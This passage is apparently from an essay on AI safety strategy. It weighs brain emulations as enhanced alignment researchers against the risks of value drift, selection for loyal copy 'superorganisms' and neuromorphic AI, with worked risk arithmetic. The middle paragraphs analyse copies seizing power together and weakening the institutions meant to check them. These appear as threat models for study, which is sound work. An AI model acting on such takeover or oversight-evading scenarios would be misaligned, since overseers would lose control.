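The enhanced researchers could also be emulated people. Carlsmith quotes a January 2024 MIRI strategy update in which Yudkowsky and Soares gave "uploading", another name for emulation, as an example of the enhancement they wanted.

An emulated person would keep the original's goals only if the copy were accurate enough. Bostrom thinks a cruder technique would probably come first and produce a distorted version of a human mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, adds that an emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve human values than to do a paid job. A company could therefore have a productive emulated worker before anyone knew whether it had kept the original's values. Carlsmith suggests that giving an AI good motives might even be easier than creating an emulation with the right ones, because developers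 put so much effort into shaping what AI systems want.

Even a perfect emulation would live under conditions that no human has experienced. If it ran 100 times faster than a biological brain, it would live through a century every year, and nobody knows what several centuries of work would do to a person's values. Its owner could also edit it, perhaps to remove boredom or make it more obedient. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that one advantage of emulations over AI may be that people would understand their performance better, but notes that this would be less true of modified emulations.

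Copying emulated people could change the values of a whole population without anyone editing their minds. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Much less is lost when one copy of a person is deleted if others with nearly the same memories continue. In their summary of the argument, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala explain that these "superorganisms" would benefit mostly from the ease of duplicating emulations and preserving those with useful traits.

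This selection could be very fast. Suppose one emulation in 100 has a trait, such as extreme loyalty, that leads owners to copy it 10 per cent more often than the others. After about 48 rounds of copying, half the population would have that trait. This would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than a year with weekly copying. The population could drift from ordinary human values even if every emulation started as an accurate copy of a decent person.

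Shulman concluded that superorganisms could increase the risk of overriding human values, but could also help to solve global coordination problems. Copies can cooperate more easily than strangers because they have more reason to trust one another. This would help a research team work together, but it would weaken the institution meant to check the team. In the earlier example, 100 different researchers had a 63 per cent chance of including at least one who would seize power. For 100 identical copies of one researcher, the chance is 1 per cent, but if one copy would seize power, all of them would.

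In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes the paper as another argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson's own book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which many groups of copies compete in a market economy. Competition would make it harder for any one group to take over, but it would also increase the pressure to select emulations for productivity, whatever else they valued.

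Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. They also thought the risk depended heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and developing it openly would make it safer still. If attackers can easily steal computing power, emulation is more likely to destabilise international politics, and openness might make things worse. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore bad news, though one badly isolated test is weak evidence of how secure computers could be.

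Emulations would probably not replace AI for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a MIRI talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", but thought it might help people build safe AI. *Superintelligence 27* describes a second transition, in which emulated people go on to develop AI. They would already be fast and numerous, so they would be better placed to control it than biological people, but the world would have to survive both the transition to emulation and the transition to AI.

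Suppose building AI directly carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the transition to emulation a 10 per cent risk. Emulation lowers the total risk only if emulated researchers can cut the risk from AI below about 22 per cent, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 is about 0.3. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that adding a second transition left the overall effect unclear. According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that biological people could solve alignment by themselves.

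Bostrom thought emulation research would probably produce brain-like, or neuromorphic, AI before it produced emulations. Such an AI would not inherit anybody's values, and its makers might build it without fully understanding it. If there is an even chance that neuromorphic AI comes first, and it carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 per cent, even if emulated researchers could make AI perfectly safe. This is the same as the risk from building AI directly.

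Bostrom was comparing neuromorphic AI with systems whose makers had worked out the mathematics of their behaviour. AI companies now train neural networks they don't understand well either, so this kind of spillover might add little danger while that continues. It would matter much more during a halt, because a laboratory trying to emulate a researcher could discover how to build the kind of AI everyone else had agreed not to build.
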